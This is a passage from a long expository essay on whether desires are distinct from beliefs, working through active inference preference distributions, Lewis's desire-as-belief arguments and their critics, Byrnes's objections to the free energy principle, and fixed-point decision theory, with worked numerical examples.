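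The preference has no effect on the agent's behaviour at this stage, because every policy leads to blue and so has the same risk, which is 2.30 if C gives red 0.9. Suppose the agent then finds a door and learns that the room behind it is equally likely to be red or blue. Going through the door has a risk of 0.51, so the agent is now six times as likely to go through as to stay where it is. The agent was disposed to seek red all along, and its preference passes Michael Smith's test for a desire because it outlasted the discovery that the agent's surroundings weren't red.

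Junker and colleagues call C a store of desires because the agent uses it as the benchmark when selecting a policy, and because C doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the structure of its environment. The mathematics doesn't restrict C to food and shelter, so it could also hold a chess player's judgement of which positions are good, or a moral judgement.

The two theories also describe temptation differently. An optimistic agent on a diet has to keep predicting that it won't eat the cake. A preference agent can recognise that cake would satisfy one of its preferences and still choose the salad, because it has made the policy of dieting very precise.

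In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reach a similar conclusion in response to the worry that active inference has no mathematical term for desire and so conflicts with the everyday explanation of action by beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that models of motor control, such as the account of the bending elbow, need not contain desires, but models of decisions do, because some of their terms encode both what an agent desires and how strongly. In the food example, each agent desires the outcome that C favours, and the strength of the desire is the log-odds in C, which are 2.2 for the first agent and 4.6 for the second.

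With this division, one person could use both mechanisms. The woman might use C to choose the fridge over the sofa, and then reach for the carton by predicting the sensations of a moving arm. Steepness would still measure how strong a desire is, but it wouldn't make a prediction a desire.

Smith and colleagues also simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. The model separates a drive to seek reward from a drive to seek information, which is roughly the difference between leaving to find food and leaving to find out what is outside. In everyday speech, we might say that an agent with either drive wanted to get out. The model's distinction is more useful in practice because the two drives would lead to different behavior if someone put food in the room.

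A more recent paper, *Active Inference* (2026), proposes a way to characterise agency in AI systems. It explicitly states that the theory preserves the structure of beliefs and desires in Hume and Davidson. Under the theory, an agent minimises expected free energy whatever it does, so if it acts strangely, it must have false beliefs, unusual preferences or a model built on wrong assumptions.

### Whether C still holds beliefs

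The scientists who developed these models mostly describe them in other terms. In the 2015 paper, Friston and his co-authors define preferred outcomes as "simply outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior". Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston write in their 2022 textbook that an agent using expected free energy has an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences, and that this "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief." *The phantastic organ* describes expected free energy as determining "the sort of creature we believe ourselves to be". In *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, goals are the outcomes that people "realistically expect (hope)" to reach, which equates hoping with expecting. Krupnik, whose theory of desire also uses the precision of policies, considers the division between belief and desire unnecessary.

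Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, show how awkward this position can be. They write that active inference needs no separate representation of how rewarding an outcome is, because prior beliefs absorb it. But their main example is a person in a restaurant deciding whether to have dessert, and whether to take it from the trolley or ask a waiter. The person's knowledge of restaurants determines which action will get the dessert, while low blood sugar, a diet or a birthday determines whether the person wants it. Pezzulo and colleagues call these two domains "largely orthogonal", since either can change without the other, and associate them with different parts of the prefrontal cortex. Humeans describe beliefs and desires in almost the same way, apart from the vocabulary.

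Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" is a technical term in this literature. It means any probability distribution over a set of states, so the fact that C is a "prior belief" doesn't settle which way it is supposed to fit the world. That depends on what the agent does with it. In the standard models, the agent revises A and B when its observations disagree with them, and when its observations disagree with C it looks for a better policy. (Some newer models do revise C from experience, and they raise difficulties of their own.)

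The textbook's claim is more than a choice of words, though, because an agent of this kind does form a belief about its own behaviour from its preferences. In the food example, the agent gives probability 0.73 to going to the first place, so before setting off it expects to eat with probability 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.66. If C gives food a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, this forecast rises to 0.75, because the agent is surer that it will go to the better place. Preferring food more therefore makes the agent expect food more, but its forecasts of 0.66 and 0.75 are lower than the corresponding probabilities in C, 0.9 and 0.99. An agent with these beliefs about the two places couldn't hold C as its expectation of what will happen, since even the better place offers food only eight times in ten.

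The notation makes it easy to confuse preferences with predictions. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues observe that authors used to write preferences as P(*o*;C), to show that the probabilities come from C, and that some later dropped the C and wrote P(*o*). But P(*o*) is also a natural way to write the probability of an observation under the agent's generative model, taking into account all the states the agent might be in. As a published example of the confusion, Champion and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston that describes the preference as "the same as" the model's probability for its evidence. They argue that preferences aren't part of the generative model, and recommend speaking of two separate distributions, a *forecast* of what will happen and a *target* that the agent wants to reach.

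Their analysis also reveals a case in which the two aren't fully independent. Suppose the agent has one target for its observations and another for the hidden states, and that A connects states to observations in both the forecast and the target. Suppose also that there are two states, one that looks like food 60% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time, and that the agent would like to observe food 80% of the time. No mixture of the two states looks like food more than 60% of the time. Solving for the target over states gives 2 for the first and −1 for the second, which aren't probabilities. In this setting, the agent's beliefs about its senses limit what it can consistently prefer, contrary to Lewis's remark that any values can go with any credences.

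Champion and colleagues note that this difficulty affects the derivations, not working programs, which can define preferences over observations alone or over states alone. It still affects how well founded the score is. They compare four formulas for expected free energy from the literature. If risk is a distance between observations, as in the food example, they can derive all four, but nobody has rigorously justified that starting point. If risk is a distance between states, the starting point has a justification, but only two of the formulas follow.

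The case for a second distribution doesn't depend on which formula is best, because every version of the score compares a forecast with a target. The agent can keep the target while correctly forecasting something else, and this would still be true if we called the target a belief.

### Certain food and probable food

Separating C from the agent's beliefs does not make C a pure measure of desire. Suppose the hungry agent, with 0.9 for food in C, finds a third place where food is certain and a fourth where food is available with probability 0.9. The fourth place matches C exactly, so its risk is 0, while the risk of the third is log(1/0.9), or 0.105. The agent therefore slightly prefers the place where it will sometimes go hungry, and chooses it with probability 0.53. Raising the precision of policies to 10 increases that probability to 0.74.

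The reason becomes clear when the formula for risk is split in two:

risk = (average of −log C(*o*) under the policy) − (entropy of the policy's outcomes)

The first part behaves like an ordinary utility with its sign reversed. It is 0.105 for certain food and 0.325 for a 90% chance of food, so on this part alone the agent would choose the certain food. But the outcome of going to the fourth place has an entropy of 0.325, and subtracting this reduces its risk to 0. One of the other formulas that Champion and colleagues discuss counts this entropy as a gain in information, so the agent in effect gets credit for finding out whether it will be fed.

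Making C steeper shifts the problem without removing it. If C gives food a probability of 0.99, certain food has a risk of 0.010 and food nine times in ten has a risk of 0.144. The agent now prefers the certain meal, but it would prefer food 99 times in 100 to either. If C gives food a probability of 1, certain food has the lowest possible risk. But every policy that might fail then has infinite risk, so the agent has no basis for preferring a place with an 80% chance of food to one with a 30% chance.

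Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues (2014), in *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, treat this sort of matching as useful. They build the preference distribution from the return that each outcome brings, such as an amount of money:

C(*o*) is proportional to exp(β × return of *o*)

The parameter β is the agent's sensitivity to reward. If food has a return of 1 and no food a return of 0, a β of 2.2 gives food a probability of 0.9, and a β of 4.6 gives it 0.99. Moutoussis and colleagues keep β separate from the precision of policies, which they interpret as the agent's confidence that it can reach its goals. This separation improves on the many models of choice that use a single parameter for noise, exploration and sensitivity to reward. Moutoussis and colleagues add that an agent may have good reasons to want a mixture of outcomes, for example to preserve resources or to share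 goods with others.

A preference distribution that assigns 0.9 to food and 0.1 to hunger can mean that the agent wants food moderately, or that it wants food on nine occasions out of ten, and the formula does not distinguish between them. An animal can have reason to prefer variety, since always feeding at the best patch might exhaust it. But someone who wants to eat tonight has no such reason to want a one-in-ten chance of hunger. This ambiguity is to be expected, because the quantity began as a prediction, and a prediction is meant to match frequencies.

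### Soft and hard preferences

Few researchers have examined how the shape of C affects what an agent does. Torresan and colleagues tested this effect on agents in a three-by-three grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It could see which square it was in but had to learn what its actions did, so A was known and B was not. An episode lasted five steps, and the agent considered all 256 sequences of four moves. Only the six sequences with two moves right and two down lead to the goal.

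The agents differed in two ways. Those with *hard* preferences had nearly all the probability in C on one square, while those with *soft* preferences had it spread over several squares, with more on squares nearer the goal. Agents with *goal shaping* had a separate preference distribution for each step, and these distributions marked out a route, while the other agents had a single distribution for the whole episode. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

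With goal shaping, the agents with hard preferences did best, and all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences took longer to learn and occasionally failed even after that. Without goal shaping, both kinds learned more slowly. Their success fell sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered, and in most later episodes at least 60% of them reached the goal. Agents with soft preferences did slightly better in this condition, spending 15% of the whole experiment at the goal, compared with 14.2% for those with hard preferences. A difference of that size is weak evidence when it comes from ten agents of each kind in one small grid.

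The fall in performance is more informative because it comes from the same feature of risk that made uncertain food attractive. Without goal shaping, the agents came to rate some policies that don't lead to the goal above policies that do. They had rarely tried the policies they overrated and could predict little about where those policies led.

Suppose, for example, that C gives 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. An agent that knows a four-move route to the goal predicts with certainty that it will be in another square after each of the first three moves, at a risk of 4.61 each time, and at the goal after the fourth, at a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent doesn't know where another policy leads, it gives each square a probability of one ninth after every move. The risk is then 1.91 per move, or 7.6 in total, so the unknown policy scores much better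 than the route that works. Goal shaping solves this problem for agents with hard preferences, because C then favours the intermediate squares at the right moments and the known route matches it at every step.

The agents succeeded as often as they did partly because they considered all the policies together instead of following only the most probable one. For each possible move, they added up the probabilities of all the policies that had it as the next move, and made the move with the highest total. Six policies whose next move was right or down could therefore outweigh a single bad one.

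Torresan and colleagues also see an advantage in the error. An agent drawn to unfamiliar policies learns where they lead, so the risk term gives it another reason to explore. The agents without goal shaping eventually found all six routes, while those with it learned less about the grid and might do worse if something blocked their usual path. Torresan and colleagues consider specifying C to be in effect the same task as designing a reward function in reinforcement learning, where engineers have long known that intermediate rewards speed up learning. However, a reward function normally ranks outcomes without rewarding an agent for being unsure which will occur.

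## The view that wanting and predicting are different kinds of work

Many philosophers and engineers see no reason to write preferences as probabilities. In their view, an agent has to work out both what is likely and what is worth pursuing, and a state that is good for one of these tasks will be bad for the other. David Lewis gave the philosophical version of this position when he remarked that any values can go with any credences. Engel (2015), in *Une croyance nommée désir*, traces the idea to Hume, who held that any belief could accompany any desire. Lewis also tried to prove that one appealing way of linking values to credences is impossible.

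### Desire as belief

*Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1988) begins with someone voting on whether their philosophy department should hire Neiss or Meane. Neiss is the voter's affable old friend. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly chooses Meane, believing that this would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume would say that a belief has moved the voter against every desire. Lewis replies that desires can be cold as well as warm, and that the desire to hire the best candidate is a cold one.

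The opponent might answer that this cold desire is nothing more than the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis turned that answer into an equation. Let M be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and M° (pronounced "M halo") the proposition that it would be good if Meane got it. P is the voter's credence and V measures desirability on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the *Desire-as-Belief thesis*, a rational person always has

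V(M) = P(M°)

and likewise for every other proposition. M° could be any proposition at all, provided that it stays the same while the person's credences change.

Lewis published a simpler refutation in *Desire as belief II* (1996), and Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set it out in a few lines. It needs one more premise, *invariance*: finding out that M is true doesn't change how desirable M is. Suppose the voter learns that Meane got the job. If the thesis still holds, V(M) now equals P(M° given M). By invariance, V(M) also equals what it was before, P(M°). Therefore

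P(M° given M) = P(M°)

So the voter must treat whether Meane gets the job as irrelevant to whether it would be good. That may hold at first, but evidence can change it. Suppose the voter has a credence of 0.5 in M and 0.6 in M°, and treats them as independent. A reliable colleague then says that at least one is true.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
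| Meane gets the job, and that isn't good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Meane doesn't get it, but it would have been good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Meane doesn't get it, and it wouldn't have been good | 0.20 | 0 |
| P(M°) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| P(M° given M) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The colleague's remark rules out the fourth possibility, so by Bayes's rule the probabilities of the other three increase proportionally. The thesis alone now implies that the desirability of M is 0.75, but the thesis and invariance together imply that it is 0.6. Anyone who isn't already certain about M or M° could get evidence of this kind, so a rational person could keep to the thesis only by refusing to learn from such evidence.

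Lewis's first proof, from 1988, is more laborious but shows more clearly where the trouble comes from. It uses Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each would be *given* the proposition. Suppose Meane's references may be forged. If they are genuine, Meane has a 90% chance of getting the job, and the appointment would have value 1. If they are forged, the chance is 10% and the value 0. The voter thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. News that Meane had got the job would make it 90% likely that the references were genuine, so V(M) is 0.9. But the voter's credence that appointing Meane would be good is only 0.5.

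V(M) and P(M°) agree if the voter is certain about the references and disagree whenever the voter is uncertain. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains that when evidence shifts the voter's credences, P(M°) changes linearly, whereas V(M) changes as a ratio of two linear functions.

### Which predictive theories the result touches

Lewis attacked the idea that wanting something is believing it to be good. In active inference, a desire for warmth is a high probability of being warm and involves no belief that warmth is good. Still, Lewis let any proposition serve as the halo, so we can try using the outcome itself, which gives V(warm) = P(warm).

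This is even easier to refute than the original. If the agent is 90% sure that it will be warm, being warm has a desirability of 0.9 and not being warm 0.1. Jeffrey's averaging rule then gives "warm or not warm" a desirability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. But the agent is certain that it will be one or the other, so the equation gives 1. Only an agent with no uncertainty could satisfy both the rule and the equation. The equation would also make the agent want most whatever it had just found out. So if desirabilities average as decision theory requires, a desire can't simply be the agent's current credence in an outcome.

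Most defenders of the one-model view identify desire with a steep prior, which in the temperature example stayed at 37 °C whatever the sensors read. Lewis's arguments require the agent to condition on evidence, so they don't apply to a distribution that the agent never conditions, such as this prior or the preference distribution in later models. But this reply weakens the one-model view, because if the agent updates its desires by a different rule from its beliefs, or doesn't update them at all, then the two differ in more than strength. That is most of what separatists claim.

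Clark's version in *Beyond desire?* has a better defence against Lewis's argument. The argument requires one fixed proposition for each desire, and Clark's webs of predictions don't provide one, because the predictions that make up a wish to see a film are different on Monday and on Friday evening. *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (Klein, 2021) nonetheless uses Lewis's argument against predictive theories.

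### Conditional belief and expected goodness

The voter's credence that hiring Meane would be good *if Meane got the job* was 0.6 both before and after the colleague's remark. Huw Price therefore proposed in 1989 that desirability should equal this conditional credence. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that Lewis's refutation doesn't work against Price's version, and that Lewis instead argued that it comes down to a different thesis:

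V(X) = P(G given X)

Here G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Lewis objected that this formula commits its defender to a much stronger claim than that some beliefs motivate, because it implies that all rational people have the same ultimate aim. He did not try to refute the formula itself.

The formula suits the one-model view rather well because it ranks all the agent's possible actions using a single probability distribution. If G is "I feel better", the formula resembles Krupnik's theory, in which the top level of desire is an expectation of feeling better. If G is "there is milk in my tea", it ranks actions by how likely they are to get milk into the tea. But the distribution doesn't determine G. Two agents with the same credences about everything could use different Gs and so want different things, as a Humean would expect.

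Broome (1991) argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and that Humeans and their opponents can both accept this. In the case of the doubtful references, the expected goodness of Meane's appointment, given that it happens, is 0.9, the same as in Jeffrey's theory. Broome's thesis is consistent because it averages goodness the way Jeffrey's theory averages value. It constrains how strong a desire should be, and a Humean can treat it as a rule for coordinating two separate states.

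### Invariance and the other premises

Other critics have challenged invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, point out that it contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using. In Jeffrey's theory, desirability is usually read as news value, that is, how welcome it would be to learn that something is true. What one already knows is not news. Suppose that having milk is 2 units better than not having it, and that learning a triviality has a value of 0. News of milk is then worth 2 × (1 − P), where P is the probability that there is milk. At 50% it is worth 1, at 90% it is worth 0.2, and to someone certain of having milk it is worth nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates holds that people desire only what they don't already have.

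The news value of having milk falls as its probability rises, whereas on the one-model view the strongest desires are among the firmest predictions. The contrast is smaller than it looks, because news value measures what the woman still has to gain. The difference in value between having milk and not having it stays at 2 units as the probability changes. A Humean would call this difference the strength of her desire, and we can't infer it from how likely she thinks milk is.

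Dropping invariance doesn't rescue the original thesis, because Bradley and Stefánsson refute every version with only two levels of goodness without assuming invariance. They show that versions with more levels are consistent with decision theory, but only if the content of a proposition about value can change. Hájek and Pettit had already proposed that the voter's state of mind partly determines which proposition "hiring Meane would be good" expresses. After the colleague's remark, the sentence could then express a new proposition whose probability is still 0.6. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, since for any degree of desire we can find some proposition with a matching probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established ethical theories already make goodness or rightness depend on the agent's state of mind, so those theories give a reason for the change in content.

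Bradley and List keep the content fixed and restrict the evidence. They divide each possible world into ordinary facts and facts about value, and consider a person who regards the two as independent. The thesis still holds after this person learns any ordinary fact. The colleague's remark made it fail only because the remark mixed the two kinds of fact. Where someone does see a correlation between what is true and what is good, Bradley and List think invariance loses its appeal. In their example, people judge athletes by the decathlon. Slow sprinters who are good at the high jump may hope that the high jump counts for more, and learning that they will sprint well could reverse this hope. Their construction does not cover the case of the references, because the value of Meane's appointment depends on an ordinary fact, as does the value of most things that people want.

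Campbell claims that the table begs the question. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It would trivially be good for H to be true, so under the thesis V(H) is 1 and V(not H) is 0. Jeffrey's averaging then makes V(M) equal to P(H given M). Since the thesis also makes V(M) equal to P(M°), the credence in M° must already be conditional on M, and learning M can't change it. The table is therefore wrong to treat M and M° as logically independent. This reply is vulnerable to Lewis's 1976 argument that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument against the thesis, and that philosophers still dispute Lewis's result.

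Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result but suggest that causal decision theory may avoid it. This theory values an act by what it would cause and ignores what the act is evidence for. Appointing Meane wouldn't make the references genuine, so a causal theorist would value the appointment at 0.5, which is also the voter's credence that it would be good. Philosophers disagree over whether causal decision theory avoids the result in general.

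Lewis succeeded against the thesis as stated, but the replies show that little is needed to restore a link between desires and beliefs about value. His result is also about what rationality permits, and a brain could use one kind of state for both wanting and predicting without being perfectly rational. To argue that these are different processes, a separatist needs evidence about how agents learn.

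### Learning what is likely and learning what to do

In decision theory, the probability of milk and the value of milk are separate numbers. Many reinforcement-learning agents also keep them apart, using a model to predict what will happen and an estimate of the expected reward. Suppose a delivery robot tries a shortcut ten times, finds the gate open three times, and estimates the chance of an open gate at 0.3. If an open gate saves ten minutes, the shortcut saves three minutes on average. The robot can set the value of a saved minute to zero when the depot drops its deadlines, or raise the chance of an open gate when a new caretaker starts unlocking it, without changing the other number. A robot that stored only the combined figure would have to relearn it after either change.

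The two quantities also have to be learned from different feedback. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, argues that correcting a forecast and acting to make one come true can't be the same algorithm. Suppose someone expects the bus to get them to work at nine and arrives at ten past. Their arrival time shows what the forecast should have been, so they can correct it by ten minutes. In machine learning this is *supervised* learning, or *self-supervised* learning if the data provide the answers. But arriving late doesn't show what they should have done instead. The train might have been quicker, or it might have broken down. They have to try it to find out, so choosing an action is a problem for reinforcement learning.

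Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and works on AI safety, accepts much of predictive processing. Byrnes agrees that the cortex has a generative model, which improves by correcting its errors and includes the person's own actions. For example, someone about to stand up predicts that their head will move and their chair will shift. Byrnes also grants that the *critic*, the part of a reinforcement learner that estimates future reward, learns from errors much as a predictor does. But the *actor*, the part that chooses what to do, has to balance trying new things against repeating what has worked. Byrnes places the critic mainly around the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the generative model mainly in the cortex.

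The spinal reflexes in Adams and colleagues' theory are an exception to Byrnes's claim that action has no ground truth. When a muscle is longer than predicted, the error indicates that the muscle should contract. His argument is much stronger for choices made before any movement, such as whether to take the bus, because no circuit is wired to turn the error of being late into the right alternative choice.

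Byrnes also complains that the word "prediction" covers too much. A weather-forecasting computer generates a signal now that is supposed to approximate a later one. A thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature only in the sense that it switches the heater on when the room gets cold. Byrnes asks what would happen if two thermostats controlled one heater. Suppose one is set to 20 °C and the other to 22 °C. The room will settle at about 20 °C if the heater runs only when both call for heat, and at about 22 °C if either is enough. This is easy to work out from the wiring. If we call the settings predictions, we have two incompatible forecasts for the same room and still need to look at the wiring to work out its temperature.

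### Wishful thinking

An agent whose desires influence its forecasts may choose badly even by its own standards. In the earlier example, where milk was worth 10 to the woman, a 20% chance of milk in the fridge scored 2 and the shop scored 6, so she went to the shop. Suppose wanting milk raises her estimate to 70%. The fridge now scores 7, so she relies on it, and four times out of five she finds no milk. Wanting milk more would make this worse if it raised her estimate further.

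In the discussion below the post, Byrnes argues that the remedy is to keep plans and desires separate from beliefs and to update them differently. Byrnes thinks people manage this fairly well, since they don't keep opening their wallets in the hope of finding a pile of cash. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking*, a post on the same forum, describes a subtler failure. Someone thinking through possible futures may want to avoid dwelling on the bad ones, and the easiest way is to judge them unlikely. They are then unprepared for trouble they could have foreseen.

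This is a serious problem for the optimistic version of predictive processing, in which agents act because they overestimate how warm or well fed they are, but not for the version with a separate preference distribution.

### The reply to Byrnes

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (3 March 2023) concedes that systems "almost always" implement perception and the choice of actions separately, but argues that the two still form a coupled system worth studying as a whole. It compares them to a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one is trained to produce fake data and the other to detect it. An engineer can inspect either network alone, but has to consider both to understand the training. The reply also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who holds that perception exists to guide action. If that is right, what an animal learns to predict depends on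 what it needs to do.

Byrnes used the example of a lizard that moves between warm and cool spots, and claimed that reinforcement learning is the normal way to describe it. The reply argues that neither reinforcement learning nor active inference is the default description, and that the better one is whichever better predicts the lizard's behaviour. It also argues that active inference is the more general theory, because a common form of reinforcement learning follows from it as a special case when observations are unambiguous.

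These are good reasons for a unified theory, but they don't answer Byrnes's point about learning. Two processes can be tightly coupled and still need different information to improve. The reply holds that goals are "just beliefs about the future", but it also grants that the free energy principle doesn't explain where those beliefs come from. It treats them as an extra assumption of active inference. A separatist could accept this description and call the extra assumption the agent's desires.

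### Deep Blue and the unwritten blog post

In December 2025 the dispute came up again on LessWrong, a forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. His post *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* describes a trick for getting out of bed, which is to form an image of getting up, put it where the mind keeps its pending movements, and let it happen. The image feels like a prediction, but Yudkowsky classes it as a plan because its role is to control the body. He warns against confusing the trick with talking oneself into a belief. His description is close to Adams and colleagues' account of how a movement starts, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In his view, the brain has reused some predictive machinery to send control signals, as the body has reused superoxide, a destructive by-product of metabolism, as a signalling molecule. He considers this an accident of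 biology that reveals no deep connection between predicting and planning.

The main evidence in the post is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It worked out which positions could follow from a move and used a separate function to score them, so changing the scores wouldn't have changed where a bishop can go. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky calls prediction and planning "incredibly distinct as structures of cognitive work". He compares equations that add the two together, along with an entropy term, to a town sign that gives the sum of the town's elevation, population and founding year. Expected free energy is such an equation, and its entropy term made an agent prefer a place with food nine times in ten to one where food was certain.

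Another commenter partly disagreed. The commenter accepted that an agent can keep wanting and predicting separate when it has only a handful of hypotheses and actions. But someone deciding what to write in a blog post can't consider every possible string of characters, so they have to consider smaller questions, such as whether to include a certain idea and whether to write for a reader like Alice or one like Bob. They need to predict whether the post will include the idea when they choose the reader, and predict which reader they will choose when they decide whether to include the idea.

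Suppose that a post for Alice would be worth 10 with the idea and 2 without it, while a post for Bob would be worth 4 with the idea and 6 without it. A writer who thinks there is a 50% chance of including the idea expects a post for Alice to be worth 6 and one for Bob to be worth 5, chooses Alice, and then has good reason to include the idea. A writer who puts the chance at 20% expects 3.6 for Alice and 5.6 for Bob, chooses Bob, and leaves the idea out. Each forecast leads to choices that tend to make it come true, but the second writer ends up with a post worth 6 when one worth 10 was available.

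Another comment in the thread describes this as a loop that any intelligent agent may face, because the smarter an agent is, the harder its own choices are to predict. Deep Blue faced a simple form of this loop. To score a move, it had to predict its own play several moves later, and it did so by assuming it would choose whatever its scoring function favoured. Its forecasts of its own moves therefore depended on its values, although its model of the rules was independent of them.

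So planners that must work piece by piece can't keep their plans out of their predictions. This limits Yudkowsky's claim, but it doesn't make wanting a kind of predicting. Both writers valued the four possible posts at 10, 2, 4 and 6, whatever they expected to write. Without those values, neither forecast would have given them a reason to choose Alice or Bob.

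## The view that goals are forces acting on beliefs

In the blog-post example, a writer who expected to leave an idea out chose a reader for whom leaving it out made sense. *Agents as webs of beliefs*, an informal essay on the theory of agents from June 2026, treats every action as a prediction that makes itself true. Its author agrees with Friston and Clark that an agent acts by predicting what it will do, but disagrees that a goal has to be a firm prediction. He or she defines a goal as a belief whose probability some force keeps pushing up, though that probability can stay low. For example, a runner can aim to win a race while thinking she will probably lose.

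### A web of beliefs

The essay drops the assumption that an agent has one probability distribution over everything. Each belief is roughly consistent with its neighbours, but beliefs that are far apart may contradict each other. Concepts connect beliefs. For example, when an agent sees the front half of a cat come round a corner, its concept of a cat leads it to expect the back half.

Two formal theories inspired this picture. Oliver Richardson's *probabilistic dependency graphs* combine many pieces of probabilistic information that may conflict, and measure how inconsistent they are. In *Garrabrant induction*, named after Scott Garrabrant, imaginary traders bet on propositions, and the market prices serve as the agent's probabilities. Neither theory lets concepts build on other concepts, as human concepts seem to. The essay seeks a theory that does, but doesn't yet have one.

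Some beliefs in the web make themselves true. The author classes such a belief as an action if the agent expects this to happen through something outside the web that responds to the belief. Muscles are the obvious example, as in Adams and colleagues' theory of movement, but people can respond too. A candidate who sincerely expects to win an election may attract helpers who notice that confidence. An intention also works this way if the agent's later self remembers it and carries it out.

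This helps to explain why people procrastinate even when they know what they should do, which would be puzzling if agents simply took the best action they could find. In a web of beliefs, a person must also expect to do it, and that expectation depends on habits, bad memories and self-image as well as reasoning. The author describes a former alcoholic who builds an identity around being sober and celebrates each milestone. This makes another day without a drink easier to predict, and so easier to bring about. Evidence can't settle such a belief in the ordinary way, because whichever prediction the person adopts may turn out to be right.

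### Choosing among beliefs that would come true

The idea of actions as self-fulfilling beliefs comes from Abram Demski's *FixDT* (2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory". Demski gives Garrabrant most of the credit for it. For example, if a placebo cures only those who expect it to, even if they know it is a placebo, then a patient who expects to recover and one who expects to stay ill will both be right.

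Demski represents such cases with a function that takes the probabilities an agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be correct if the agent adopted them. A *fixed point* is a set of probabilities that the function returns unchanged. FixDT requires the agent to adopt a fixed point, so that adopting its beliefs doesn't make them incorrect, and to choose the one with the highest expected utility. The patient therefore expects to recover. If motors or muscles respond to an agent's beliefs, the same procedure can choose its movements, and the agent needs no separate list of possible actions.

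An agent would still have to learn which beliefs have this power, and Demski doubts that it always could. A reviewer of the post supplies a formula for a motor that responds to a robot's beliefs. If the robot forecasts a 60% chance that the motor will turn on, the motor turns on 79% of the time. If the robot raises its forecast to 79%, the motor turns on 92% of the time, so the robot soon approaches 100% as it corrects its forecasts. With a different formula, a forecast of 60% makes the motor turn on only 50.4% of the time. The robot's forecasts then fall back towards 50%, although a forecast of 100% would also have come true. Demski thinks agents can probably learn the fixed points that attract nearby beliefs but not those that repel them, so an agent may settle on a terrible fixed point and miss a wonderful one.

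One remedy from active inference is to bias the agent's beliefs towards success. Demski illustrates this with an imaginary news network whose reports can start bank runs. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecasts. Its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, which causes more runs. The executives then tell them to forecast 10% fewer runs than they expect. This could work, but viewers may notice the bias and add the 10% back. Demski also asks why anyone would still call the reported numbers probabilities, since they are no longer meant to be accurate.

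The essay's author instead objects that *FixDT* leaves the utility function outside the beliefs. The agent must also find and compare every fixed point, which is a lot of work for a person deciding whether to go for a run. The author therefore looks for a way to put goals inside the web of beliefs.

### Winning a race

Suppose a runner thinks there is a 25% chance that she will train this month. Her chance of winning next month's race is 36% if she trains and 4% if she doesn't. Her overall chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12, or 12%.

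Now suppose she represents her goal by setting the probability of winning to 0.28, as active inference seems to recommend. Her beliefs are now inconsistent. If she keeps both beliefs about what training achieves, she has to raise her probability of training to 0.75. Because the belief that she will train is self-fulfilling, she becomes more likely to train.

The author points out two problems. The first is that someone who only wants to win should train for certain, not with probability 0.75. The author attributes the 0.75 to her initial 25%, but that figure doesn't affect the result if her beliefs about what training achieves stay the same. The 0.75 follows from setting the goal at 0.28, and a goal of 0.20 would have given 0.5. The second problem is that training can't raise her chance of winning above 0.36. If she sets the goal at 0.5, she can reconcile her beliefs only by changing what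 she thinks training achieves.

Even a goal of 0.28 may distort those beliefs. Jeffrey's rule, the standard way to absorb a new probability, changes the probabilities of winning and losing but keeps the probability of everything else *given* a win and *given* a loss. The runner's initial probability of training is 0.75 given a win and 0.18 given a loss, so her new probability of training is 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.18, or about 0.34.

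| | Before | Same beliefs about training | Jeffrey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trains | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| She wins if she trains | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| She wins if she doesn't train | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Her estimate of winning | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Her actual chance of winning | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The last row assumes that her original beliefs about training were accurate. Under Jeffrey's rule she trains slightly more, but mostly she becomes more optimistic about what training would do. This is wishful thinking, in which a goal distorts beliefs about the world. Even if she became certain of winning, she would train with probability only 0.75, and her actual chance of winning would be 0.28.

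Jeffrey's rule would be reasonable if she had learned that the favourite was injured, because that would improve her chances whether she trained or not. But wanting to win isn't news about the race. Before she applies any rule, she needs to know which of her beliefs may change because of her goal.

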